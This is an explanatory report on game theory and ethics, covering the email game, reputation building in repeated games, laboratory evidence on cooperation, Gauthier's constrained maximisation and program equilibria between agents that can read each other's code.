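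Their theorem also assumes that, for each action, some possible type of player would choose it whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are the selfish and the unconditional ethical types. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) objects that this assumption in effect gives up all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. If it were common knowledge that nobody was selfish, for instance, players would not have the doubt that starts the unravelling towards defection.

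### Do people reason this far?

Rubinstein accepted that the result conflicts with intuition. After 17 messages, most of us would expect both friends to go to the second branch. An obvious explanation is that real people don't follow the argument through 17 steps.

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, estimated how far people do go. In her experiment, 93% of participants were rational and 71% were also rational enough to believe that others were. Only 44% also held this belief at the second level (they believed that others believed it), and 22% held it at the third level or beyond. These are the beliefs that the message game requires:

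| Position in the message game | What defecting requires | Share of Kneeland's participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, no message** | Believing that others are rational | 71% |
| **Player 2, no confirmation** | The same belief at the second level | 44% |
| **Player 1, one message and no reply** | The same belief at the third level | 22% |

Each further message adds a level of reasoning, so even four or five would stop most people from reaching the conclusion. The percentages are only a rough guide, though. *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues, 2020) warns that the depth of reasoning researchers measure can depend heavily on the game they use.

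Players who reason less deeply also affect those who reason perfectly. Suppose 5% of ethical player 2s cooperate without waiting for a confirmation, because they are unconditional or haven't thought it through. Consider a player 1 with g = 2 who has received one message and no reply. There is a 47.4% chance that her confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, there is still a 5% chance that player 2 will cooperate. If he always cooperates after a confirmation, the total chance that he cooperates is exactly 50%, so she can cooperate. He can then safely cooperate once he has her confirmation, which stops the unravelling.

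According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Harvey Lederman makes a similar argument about the original game. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other is not perfectly rational, the two can coordinate after a few messages. Lederman concludes that common knowledge of rationality is a useful simplification but generally false of real people.

Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson instead suggest that exchanges stay short because sending messages or attending to them lowers a player's payoff. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions of the game in the laboratory and generally found no support for this explanation. There is therefore a strong case against using Rubinstein's conclusion as a forecast, but it is less clear what should replace it.

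### Why public announcements help

Someone who sends an email can't be sure the other person has received it. If someone trustworthy announces to both players together that player 2 is ethical, this doubt disappears, as it did when the student said aloud that the instructor would be late. In the test for common p-belief, F is the announcement. Whenever it happens, both players are almost certain that it has, so they are nearly certain at every level.

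The announcement doesn't have to be certain to reach both players. If each player independently has a 10% chance of missing it, each one who hears it is 90% sure that the other did too. When both hear it, player 2's ethics are common 0.9-belief.

Written messages can work in the same way if both players tend to receive them together. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players, rather than one player informing the other, and they can coordinate as long as messages rarely get lost. Coles and Shorrer find in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that players may be able to coordinate if the arrivals of different messages are correlated closely enough. A player who has received a message can then be more confident that the others have received theirs.

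In larger groups, it matters who hears things together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a revolt if at least three take part, counting themselves. People know only their own threshold and those of the people they talk to. If they form a square, in which each talks to two neighbours, everyone knows of three people who are willing, but nobody joins. Each person doesn't know whether the person opposite is willing, and knows that neither neighbour knows whether the other is willing. If three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of them, those three can revolt, because their willingness is common knowledge among them.

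A series of private assurances can likewise leave conditional ethical players unwilling to act, even when all of them are informed. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups that hold public meetings with some members missing from each one, and finds that coordination can still fail.

Lederman doubts that even public events create true common knowledge. Suppose two people look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. Neither can judge its height exactly, so the first can't rule out that it looks 299 cm tall to the second, who in that case couldn't rule out that it looks 298 cm tall to the first. If this chain continues, it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, though both can see that it is. Daniel Immerman replies that the chain breaks if both know that certain heights are impossible, for instance because someone has stolen every mast between 100 and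 300 cm. A clear announcement leaves a similar gap in the possibilities, since there are usually few cases between hearing that player 2 is ethical and not hearing it.

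## What changes when the players meet repeatedly?

Doubt about a player's ethics can make cooperation easier when player 2 will later meet other people who know how he behaved, although it mostly made cooperation harder in the one-off games so far. A selfish driver who passes today may persuade tomorrow's driver that he is ethical, and can then steal her spot. His reputation is the probability others assign to his being ethical. He has a reason to protect it only while they are unsure, because he cannot change the mind of someone who is already certain.

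### Two rounds of the parking game

Suppose the same player 2 plays the parking game twice, each time behind a different player 1, and the second player 1 knows what happened in the first round. Player 2 is ethical with probability p. An ethical player 2 always passes, while a selfish one wants the highest total payoff over the two rounds. In a single round, player 1 moves aside only if p is at least 3/4, so assume p is below 3/4.

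1. In round two, a selfish player 2 steals, because he has no further use for a reputation. The second player 1 therefore moves aside only if she now thinks he is ethical with probability at least 3/4.
2. If he stole in round one, she knows that he is selfish, so she waits. Stealing in round one gives him 3 points in total.
3. As in the earlier centipede game, a selfish player 2 has to randomise. If he always passed in round one, the second player 1 would learn nothing and wait, leaving him with 1 point. If he always stole, a pass would prove that he was ethical and earn him 1 + 3 = 4. He therefore passes with some probability x between 0 and 1.
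4. By Bayes' rule, the second player 1's belief after a pass is p ÷ (p + (1 − p)x). This has to equal exactly 3/4. If it were lower, she would wait and he would have no reason to pass. If it were higher, she would move aside and he would always pass. Solving for x gives

   x = p ÷ (3(1 − p)).

5. The first player 1 can therefore expect a pass with probability p + (1 − p)x, which comes to 4p/3. Moving aside is worth four times that, or 16p/3, so she moves aside if p is at least 9/16.

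A selfish player 2 is willing to randomise only if passing and stealing in round one give him the same payoff. Stealing gives him 3, and passing gives him 1 + 3y, where y is the probability that the second player 1 moves aside. The two are equal when y is 2/3. She is willing to randomise this way because, after a pass, she believes player 2 is ethical with probability 3/4, so moving aside and waiting both give her 3. Neither player can then do better.

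If p = 0.6, a selfish player 2 passes half the time, so the first player 1 sees a pass with probability 0.8 and expects 3.2 points from moving aside. If the game ended after one round, she would expect only 2.4 points from moving aside, so she would wait.

### Longer games

Each extra round multiplies the threshold by 3/4. Let t be the threshold for the rounds that will remain after this one. If p is below t, a pass has to raise player 2's reputation to exactly t, which means that he passes with overall probability p/t. Moving aside is then worth 4p/t to player 1, and this is at least 3 when p is at least (3/4)t. With n rounds to go, the threshold is therefore (3/4)ⁿ:

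| Rounds to go | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest p at which player 1 moves aside** | 75% | 56% | 24% | 5.6% | 0.3% |

If p is above t, a selfish player 2 passes for certain, because the next player 1 will move aside anyway and he can steal from her instead. This is how ten rounds go when p is 20%, as long as every player 1 has moved aside and player 2 has always passed:

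| Round | Player 2's reputation | Player 1 moves aside | A selfish player 2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–4** | 20% | Always | Always |
| **5** | 20% | Always | 80% of the time |
| **6** | 24% | 2/3 of the time | 67% |
| **7** | 32% | 2/3 | 63% |
| **8** | 42% | 2/3 | 57% |
| **9** | 56% | 2/3 | 43% |
| **10** | 75% | 2/3 | Never |

Although four drivers in five are selfish, the first four rounds end at (4, 1), the result that common knowledge of ethics would give. A selfish player 2 expects 7 points over the ten rounds. If everyone knew he was selfish, every player 1 would wait and he would get nothing.

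An ethical player 2 benefits less from the later rounds. From round six on, each player 1 waits a third of the time. Once one waits, nobody learns anything more about player 2, and the threshold rises because fewer rounds remain, so every later player 1 waits too. Player 2 therefore has only a 13% chance of being trusted to the end, even though he never steals a spot.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found this kind of equilibrium between competing firms. A chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, so backward induction implies that it never fights and every competitor enters. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars, even a store that doesn't would fight early entrants to maintain that belief, so competitors stay out. In Kreps and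 Wilson's example, a chance of one in a thousand is enough to deter entry when more than ten towns remain.

Reputation also requires patience. Suppose player 2 values a point in the next round at only β points now. In the two-round game, passing is worth at most 1 + 3β to a selfish player 2, which is less than the 3 he gets from stealing if β is below 2/3. Extra rounds don't change this limit, so a selfish player 2 this impatient still steals at the first opportunity, and player 1's threshold stays at 3/4. Kreps and Wilson find a similar limit for their store.

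### What does good conduct prove?

A pass is evidence that a player is ethical only to the extent that a selfish player would have been less likely to pass. In rounds one to four of the ten-round example, selfish drivers always pass, so a driver with four passes is no more likely to be ethical than one with no record. Later passes are stronger evidence because selfish drivers steal increasingly often. Even after nine passes in a row, there is a one in four chance that the driver is selfish and will steal in round ten. A pass in round ten would show that the driver is ethical, but no later player 1 could use that information.

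A long record of good behaviour can be weaker evidence that someone is ethical than a single decent act by someone with nothing more to gain. A single theft proves that the driver is selfish, but only because the model assumes that ethical drivers never steal.

Imitation hides player 2's type, but it also makes trust possible when p is low. If selfish drivers were impatient, the first pass would prove that a driver was ethical, but at p = 20% no player 1 would move aside to find out. When selfish drivers are patient, player 1 learns nothing about player 2's type in the early rounds, and she doesn't need to, because both types treat her well. She needs to know his type only when a selfish driver would soon have no reason to imitate an ethical one.

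### The prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, and it is common knowledge that both are selfish. They defect in the last round. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to round one.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) changed one assumption. Bob now thinks there is a small probability q that Ann plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Bob's previous move. Otherwise she is selfish, as Bob is known to be.

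To follow the argument with the usual payoffs, we can count only points above the 1 per round that each player gets from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Let n be the number of rounds left.

1. If Ann ever makes a move that tit for tat would not make, it becomes common knowledge that she is selfish. Both then defect for the rest of the game and get 0.
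2. It follows that if Bob has just defected, a selfish Ann defects too. Cooperating would give her away and gain her nothing.
3. If Bob has just cooperated, he can expect at least 2qn − 1 from the rest of the game. He need only cooperate until Ann defects and defect from then on. This earns him 2n if she plays tit for tat and costs him at most 1 if she doesn't.
4. If Bob has just defected, he can first cooperate once to restore good relations, at a cost of 1. He can therefore expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
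5. A selfish Ann can copy tit for tat. Her total then stays within 4 points of Bob's, because she answers each defection in the next round. She can expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 6.
6. Suppose Bob has just cooperated and Ann is tempted to defect. She would get at most 3 now and 0 afterwards. If she cooperates, she loses at most 1 now and can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 6 afterwards. Cooperating is better if n is greater than 2 + 5/q.

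With q = 10%, a selfish Ann therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player whenever more than 52 rounds remain. Bob learns nothing about her in that time, and defecting against her reduces his total payoff because she retaliates, so he can't do it often. By Kreps and colleagues' formula, at most 166 rounds of the whole game include a defection. That limit is the same whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 200,000, so in a long enough game the players cooperate nearly all the time.

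The true number is probably much smaller. In one example, Ann is certain to play tit for tat, and Bob would defect only in the last round, but one of the bounds still allows defection in the last ten.

#### How much must the players know about each other's selfishness?

Cooperation can survive even when Bob knows that Ann is selfish, if she isn't sure that he knows. She still plays tit for tat until near the end, hoping that he is unsure whether she is selfish. Bob isn't fooled, but he cooperates as if he were, because he gains more that way than by exposing her. Kreps and colleagues show that the result also holds one level up, when Ann knows that Bob knows but he isn't sure that she does. Defection throughout requires common knowledge that Ann is not a tit-for-tat player.

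The argument for defecting in every round also requires common knowledge of when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is possible if the players always know the number of rounds to within one, and almost always know it exactly, but lack common knowledge of it.

#### Not every ethical type will do

A tit-for-tat player responds to what Bob did last, while the conditional ethical players described earlier respond to what they expect him to do now, so it is harder for him to build a reputation with them. Suppose everyone knows that Bob is selfish, but Ann may be a conditional ethical player. If she is one, she expects him to defect in the last round, so she defects too, whatever he did before. Bob then gains nothing by cooperating in the round before that, and cooperation unravels. Kreps and colleagues find that with types like these, cooperation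 requires some doubt about whether each player is selfish.

Doubt about whether each player is ethical can support cooperation in a game of only two rounds. Suppose each player is ethical with probability 0.4, and ethical players lose g = 3 by exploiting a cooperator. In a single round, both players cooperate only if both are ethical, which happens in 16% of pairs. With two rounds, there is an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates in round one. A selfish player who cooperates and then defects expects 3 + 2.2 = 5.2 points, while one who defects straight away gets 4 + 1 = 5. Selfish players need at least a 1/3 chance of meeting an ethical partner for cooperating first to be worthwhile. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in a single round.

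Ethical players who cooperate unconditionally give selfish players no reason to behave well. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) point out in *Cooperation without Reputation* that there is no basis for building a reputation if altruists cooperate regardless. Bob can exploit such a player in every round without losing her cooperation.

### Can the theory explain anything at all?

The chain store fights because its competitors fear it may be a type that likes fighting, and Ann cooperates because Bob thinks she may play tit for tat. In each case the modeller chose the type. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that this choice can largely determine the outcome. For any outcome of a two-player game that gives each player more than the minimum the other could force on them, some unusual type, however improbable,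 supports an equilibrium with roughly that average outcome, provided the game is long enough.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 1% chance of being a stickler for a repeating three-round custom in which both cooperate for two rounds, then Ann defects while Bob cooperates. If anyone breaks the custom, a stickler defects for ever. Under the custom, Ann averages 3.33 points a round and Bob averages 2. Bob would prefer ordinary cooperation, but 2 is better than the 1 he would get if the custom collapsed. By the reasoning in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, two selfish players will keep to this custom at least until about 400 rounds remain. A theorist could therefore explain Bob's compliance as easily as equal sharing.

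Fudenberg and Maskin partly reply that anyone willing to judge which types are plausible can accept or reject an equilibrium according to the type it requires. Tit for tat is a plausible type because it is simple and won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for this game, but few people have met someone who insists on the three-round custom. Fixing the type can also leave few equilibria. Kreps and Wilson show that their chain-store game has essentially one, as long as competitors never take a price war as a sign that the store dislikes fighting.

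That reply is weaker than it looks, because even agreement on the type may leave the outcome open. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) reports a version of the theorem in which the same form of doubt about the players can support every outcome.

Another reply, which Camerer, Ho and Chong give in a chapter on behavioural game theory, is that a player will imitate the type they would choose to be if they could bind themselves in advance. A chain store would bind itself to fight, and a borrower to repay. In the parking game, player 2 would bind himself to pass, because a driver who could promise this would get 1 point a round instead of 0. A selfish driver would therefore naturally imitate the ethical type. The argument is less decisive in the prisoner's dilemma, where Ann would rather bind herself to the three-round custom than to tit for tat if she thought Bob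 would go along with it.

The best way to defend explanations based on ethical types is to measure how common those types are. If researchers know from one-off games how many people repay trust when they have nothing to gain, they can't adjust the share or the type afterwards to fit the results of repeated games. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) measures the share of honest players in one-off games before analysing 28 sessions of eight-round games.

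### Do borrowers protect their reputations?

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game that has the same structure as the repeated parking game. A borrower faced lenders in eight successive rounds, and each lender knew the borrower's record. These were the payoffs:

| | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
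|---|---|---|---|
| **No loan** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Loan, borrower repays** | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| **Loan, borrower defaults** | −100 | 150 | 0 |

The experimenters created the honest borrowers by making default worthless to them, and told everyone how likely a borrower was to be honest. In a single round, a lender should lend only if the borrower will repay with probability at least 110/140, or 79%. At the start of eight rounds, the threshold is 0.79 to the eighth power, or about 15%.

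As people played many of these eight-round games, their behaviour came to resemble the equilibrium. Lenders learned to lend in the early rounds but rarely in the last two. Ordinary borrowers seldom defaulted early, but usually did in rounds seven and eight if they got a loan. They also repaid more often and later into the game than the theory implied.

Camerer and Weigelt could explain the extra repayment by assuming that lenders believed another 17% of borrowers would prefer to repay, beyond those the experimenters had made honest. They called this belief a homemade prior because people brought it with them to the laboratory. It is above the 15% threshold, so it would have justified lending in round one even if the experimenters had made no borrowers honest.

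#### A stranger prediction

The theory also predicts, counterintuitively, that in the later rounds of the parking game, player 1 will trust a selfish player 2 more often when he has more to gain by stealing from her, and that he will steal no more often than before. This is because his chance of passing depends on her payoffs, while her chance of moving aside, y, depends on his payoffs. Suppose stealing gives him 5 points instead of 3. He has to remain indifferent between passing and stealing, so 1 + 5y = 5 and y rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

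Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, repeated the lending experiment and then varied the borrowers' payoffs. With the original payoffs, their results were much like Camerer and Weigelt's. When the payoffs changed, people responded systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade priors couldn't account for this, and the priors Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data did not match the earlier figure.

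So people do protect their reputations, but probably not by making the calculation the theory describes. Camerer and colleagues suggest a simpler process, in which lenders learn from past rounds whether lending pays, and most borrowers realise this and teach lenders to lend. Fitted to the lending data, this model correctly predicted 76% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 72% for a version of the equilibrium theory that allows for errors. The equilibrium version also needed a homemade prior of 91%, which Camerer and colleagues call "absurdly high". Because it treated nearly all borrowers as truly honest, it failed to predict the rise in defaults in the last two rounds.

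The 2002 study found only a modest advantage for the teaching model over 25,000 observations, and both models did far better than chance.

### Do people build reputations in the prisoner's dilemma?

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Kreps and colleagues' model directly by changing what players had reason to believe about their partners. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the four versions, in each of which people made 200 choices:

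- **Partners** played 20 games of ten rounds, with the same partner throughout each game.
- **Strangers** played 200 single rounds.
- **Computer50** was like Partners, except that each partner had a 50% chance of being a computer playing tit for tat.
- **Computer0** was the same, but with a chance of only 0.1%.

Players cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers, as the theory implies. By the end, in all three repeated versions, more than 60% of players cooperated in the first round of a game. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round. Among Strangers, it was below 30% in the last ten rounds. Partners cooperated about as much as players in Computer0, so telling people there was a tiny chance of playing a tit-for-tat computer added little to the doubts they already had.

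Players in the Strangers version had no reputation to build, yet some were still cooperating after 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller conclude that a significant number of players really are altruistic and that the reputations are "well-deserved". In the published abstract of *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they add that people's beliefs about how many others are altruistic may be about right. If so, selfish players were imitating a type of player that exists, and theorists don't need to invent one. But the samples were small, with 14 people in the Partners version.

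Cooper and colleagues looked at individual players and were less convinced. Thirty people each played two ten-round games, and cooperated in 52% of rounds in the first and 57% in the second, compared with 22% in the later rounds of a series of one-off games. The theory predicts more cooperation in repeated games, but not the pattern they observed. In the equilibrium they tested, cooperation starts near 70% and falls below 10% by round five. Actual cooperation stayed above 50% until round nine, and almost a quarter of players cooperated in round ten, when a reputation could no longer help them. Only 15 of the 60 individual records, and 3 of the 30 pairs, were fully consistent with the theory. Most players either went back to cooperating after a defection or cooperated at the very end.

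Embrey and colleagues also describe a later experiment by Cox and colleagues, in which one player moved first in each round and could see how the other had behaved in an earlier repeated game. This removed much of the uncertainty about the second player's type, which reputation depends on. If cooperation relied on that uncertainty, it should have fallen, but it rose. Cox and colleagues suggest that people decide how many rounds to play tit for tat before they defect, without working out what their partner will infer from their behaviour.

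#### Does experience destroy cooperation?

If players gradually learn to reason backwards from the last round, cooperation should disappear as they gain experience. Early studies gave conflicting results. In an experiment by Selten and Stoecker, the round in which people intended to defect became earlier, shifting from about the ninth to the seventh over the course of a dozen games. In two of Andreoni and Miller's repeated versions of the game, the first defection came later with practice.

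*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) explains the conflict using five earlier experiments, with 340 participants, and a new one. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learn to cooperate until a chosen round and then defect for good, which delays the first defection. But the round they choose also gradually gets earlier. Which effect is stronger depends on the payoffs and the length of the game. The paper's simulations imply that cooperation keeps declining, but too slowly for a laboratory session to show it reaching zero.

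*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer test, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays and made 374,251 decisions. Players earned 5 each if both cooperated and 3 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 7 and a lone cooperator 1. As in the shorter studies, players began to defect in earlier rounds, but this shift stopped after about a week. Throughout the experiment, between 15% and 20% of games had no defection.

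Mao and colleagues attribute this stability to 36 players who, in at least 80% of their games after the first week, cooperated for as long as their partner did. These players continued to do so even though they earned clearly less than the others from the second day on. The other 58 mostly behaved as the theory predicts selfish players will, cooperating at first and defecting in one of the last few rounds.

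The payoffs help to explain why these players didn't all wait until round ten to defect. A selfish player who defects in round nine gains 2 points immediately but loses 4 in round ten if the partner would have kept cooperating. If every selfish player waited until round ten, waiting would be worthwhile only if at least half of all partners were resilient cooperators, and only about 40% were.

Nearly everyone cooperated in the first rounds of a game, so the two groups were hard to tell apart. The last rounds usually revealed which group a player belonged to, but players were anonymous and got new partners after every game, so they could not use what they had learned about each other.

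## Can a player show that it is ethical?

A reputation requires past behaviour that others can see. When two drivers meet only once, player 2 has no record to show, so he needs another way to persuade player 1 that he will pass.

A player can't show that it is ethical just by saying so. If player 1 moves aside instead of waiting, an ethical player 2 gets 1 instead of 0, and a selfish one gets 3 instead of 0. Both types want her to move aside, so both would say that they are going to pass, and she learns nothing from hearing it. The automatic messages in the earlier example could get lost, but they were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the two soldiers holding a mountain pass. They could pledge to stay at their posts, but neither has much reason to believe the other's pledge, and a soldier who did believe it could take advantage of it by running.

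### Signals that cost something

A signal can separate the types if ethical players are willing to send it and selfish players are not. In the parking game, an ethical player 2 will give up at most 1 point to be trusted, and a selfish one will give up at most 3. The signal therefore has to lower an ethical player's payoff by less than 1 point and a selfish player's by more than 3.

Suppose drivers can earn a badge by helping stranded motorists. Ethical drivers partly enjoy the work, so earning a badge lowers their payoff by only 0.5 points. It would lower a selfish driver's by 3.5, so only ethical drivers earn one. Player 1 gets 4 by moving aside when she meets a driver with a badge, and 3 by waiting when she meets one without. If 60% of drivers are ethical, she averages 3.6, compared with 3 if there were no badges. Each ethical driver gains 0.5 after subtracting the points lost in earning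 the badge.

A signal that lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount can never show that a driver is ethical here. If it lowers them by 0.5, both types would send it. If it lowers them by 2, only selfish drivers would, because being trusted is worth three times as much to someone who intends to steal. The signal therefore has to lower a selfish driver's payoff by at least three times as much as an ethical driver's.

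If getting a badge took 0.5 points from ethical drivers and 2 from selfish ones, half of the selfish drivers would get one too in equilibrium. Player 1 would then be exactly 75% sure that a driver with a badge is ethical, and she would move aside for two thirds of the drivers with badges. Ethical drivers would still gain about 0.17 points, but player 1 would average 3, the same as if she always waited.

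Signalling is easier in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Bob is a conditional ethical player who will cooperate if Ann convinces him that she is ethical. Convincing him raises her payoff from 1 to 3 if she is ethical, and from 1 to 4 if she is selfish. The signal then needs to lower a selfish player's payoff by only one and a half times as much as it lowers an ethical player's.

### Binding oneself instead

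Player 2 wouldn't have to show his type if he could bind himself to pass. As noted earlier, even a selfish player 2 would gain from binding himself. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a cautious first player picks the move with the best guaranteed payoff. The second player gets 2 by staying silent and 3 by truthfully committing to a later move. In the parking game, waiting guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3. Moving aside guarantees her nothing unless player 2 commits to passing, in which case it guarantees her 4.

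*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that one-sided commitments don't help in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann binds herself to cooperate, a selfish Bob defects and gets 4. She needs a conditional commitment, such as "I will cooperate if you have committed to cooperate with me", and Bob must be able to check that she has made it.

### Gauthier's argument

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people can make such a commitment by becoming a certain kind of person. He was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep a promise once the other side has kept theirs. Player 2 faces the same question after player 1 has moved aside.

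Gauthier distinguishes two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses whatever gives her the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. In this report's terms, a constrained maximiser is a conditional ethical player who has chosen her ethics for selfish reasons.

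If players can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma, and every other pair gets 1 each. Becoming a constrained maximiser then never lowers a player's payoff and sometimes raises it. The rest of the argument, as MacIntosh summarises it in *Two Gauthiers?*, is that if it is rational to acquire this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

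#### When recognition is imperfect

Gauthier doesn't assume that people can read each other perfectly. He calls them translucent, which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but can't be certain. Whether constraint pays then depends on three numbers:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- m is the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise both defect.
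- e is the probability that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one who has misjudged them. Otherwise both defect.

With the usual payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + 2rm − (1 − r)e. The second term is what she gains by cooperating with her own kind, and the third is what she loses through exploitation. A straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 3re. Constraint therefore pays if

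m/e > 1 + 1/(2r).

This is Gauthier's condition for these payoffs. The rarer constrained maximisers are, the better they have to be at telling people apart:

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m must be more than this many times e** | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, m is 0.8 and e is 0.3. A constrained maximiser then does better than a straightforward one, with an expected payoff of 1.65 against 1.45. If e rises to 0.5, the straightforward maximiser does better, with 1.75 against 1.55.

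In the parking game, only player 2's disposition has to be visible. If player 1 moves aside only for drivers who look trustworthy to her, a trustworthy driver gets 1 when she judges him correctly, and a selfish one gets 3 when she misjudges him. A trustworthy driver therefore does better on average than a selfish one only if she is more than three times as likely to trust him.

#### Wouldn't it be better just to look constrained?

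The main objection is that a player would do even better by appearing constrained without being so. In the example with r = 0.5 and m = 0.8, a perfect impostor, whom others trust as readily as a real constrained maximiser, expects 2.2 points. Constrained maximisers would expect only 1.4 if all the players who were not constrained maximisers were such impostors.

Gauthier's reply depends on translucency. If pretending is difficult enough, the most reliable way to look trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at spotting impostors, but impostors have just as much reason to become better at pretending. Whether constraint benefits a player therefore depends on which group is more skilled. Gauthier's formula can't determine which group that is, because it takes m and e as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt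 whether people can recognise these dispositions reliably.

Critics also question the step from acquiring the disposition to acting on it. Suppose Ann has convinced Bob that she is a constrained maximiser, and he is certain to cooperate. She will get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Her disposition has already secured Bob's cooperation, so if she values it only for its results, she seems to have no reason left to follow it. Gauthier can reply that if she were the sort of person who reconsidered at this point, Bob might well have noticed. That explains why she would want to be unable to reconsider, but not why cooperating is rational for someone who can.

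Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument applies only to a single rational player joining a population that follows fixed rules. When everyone chooses a disposition, r depends on their choices. With m = 0.8 and e = 0.3, a player does better by being constrained only if more than 30% of people already are. Below that share, each person does better as a straightforward maximiser, so constrained maximisers disappear, while above it everyone has reason to join them. Gauthier's argument can therefore support a constrained population that already exists, but it doesn't explain how one could start among selfish people.

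### What changes when players can read each other's code

Software could avoid two of Gauthier's difficulties. Other players may be able to inspect a program, whereas nobody can inspect a person's character. A program's decision rule also can't change after they have read it, provided that the program they read is the one that runs.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value every dollar spent on global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and places no value on cleaning the other town's. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000 units, compared with 30,000 if both clean their own streets. But if one fund cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000.

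Now suppose that each fund's owner submits a program that reads the other program's code and then decides where the money goes. The owners now choose programs instead of actions. A Nash equilibrium in these choices is called a program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma submit this program, both get 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so two entirely selfish players can cooperate in a one-off game.

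This equilibrium is fragile because the texts must match exactly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two groups might write slightly different versions of the same program, which would defect against each other. The programs of two real charities would almost certainly differ, if only because the charities have different causes.

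### A program that runs the other program

A better program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could run the other program and copy the result, but if both programs did this, they would run each other forever.

Oesterheld's solution is to have the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on in a chain. Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain has 100 runs on average. It always ends in cooperation, which every earlier program copies, so both players get 3.

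A program that always defects gains very little against Oesterheld's program, which then cooperates only 1% of the time. The defecting program's owner gets 1.03 points on average. An owner whose program cooperates one percentage point more often loses 0.01 points on average but gains about 0.03, because Oesterheld's program copies the extra cooperation. The best reply is therefore to cooperate every time.

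Using the program also carries little risk. Against a program that always defects, its owner gets 0.99 instead of the 1 she would get by defecting. If the other players all submit either this program or one that always defects, she should use it as long as at least about one in 200 of them submits it too. An ordinary player who can't read the other's code needs one in three of the others to be cooperators to break even by cooperating, even if her ethics make defecting worthless to her.

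The two programs don't have to be the same. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that such a program and the copying program cooperate with each other, and that neither owner gains by switching programs. Cooper and colleagues note that proofs may be impossible when the other program is a large neural network, whereas the copying program only has to run the network.

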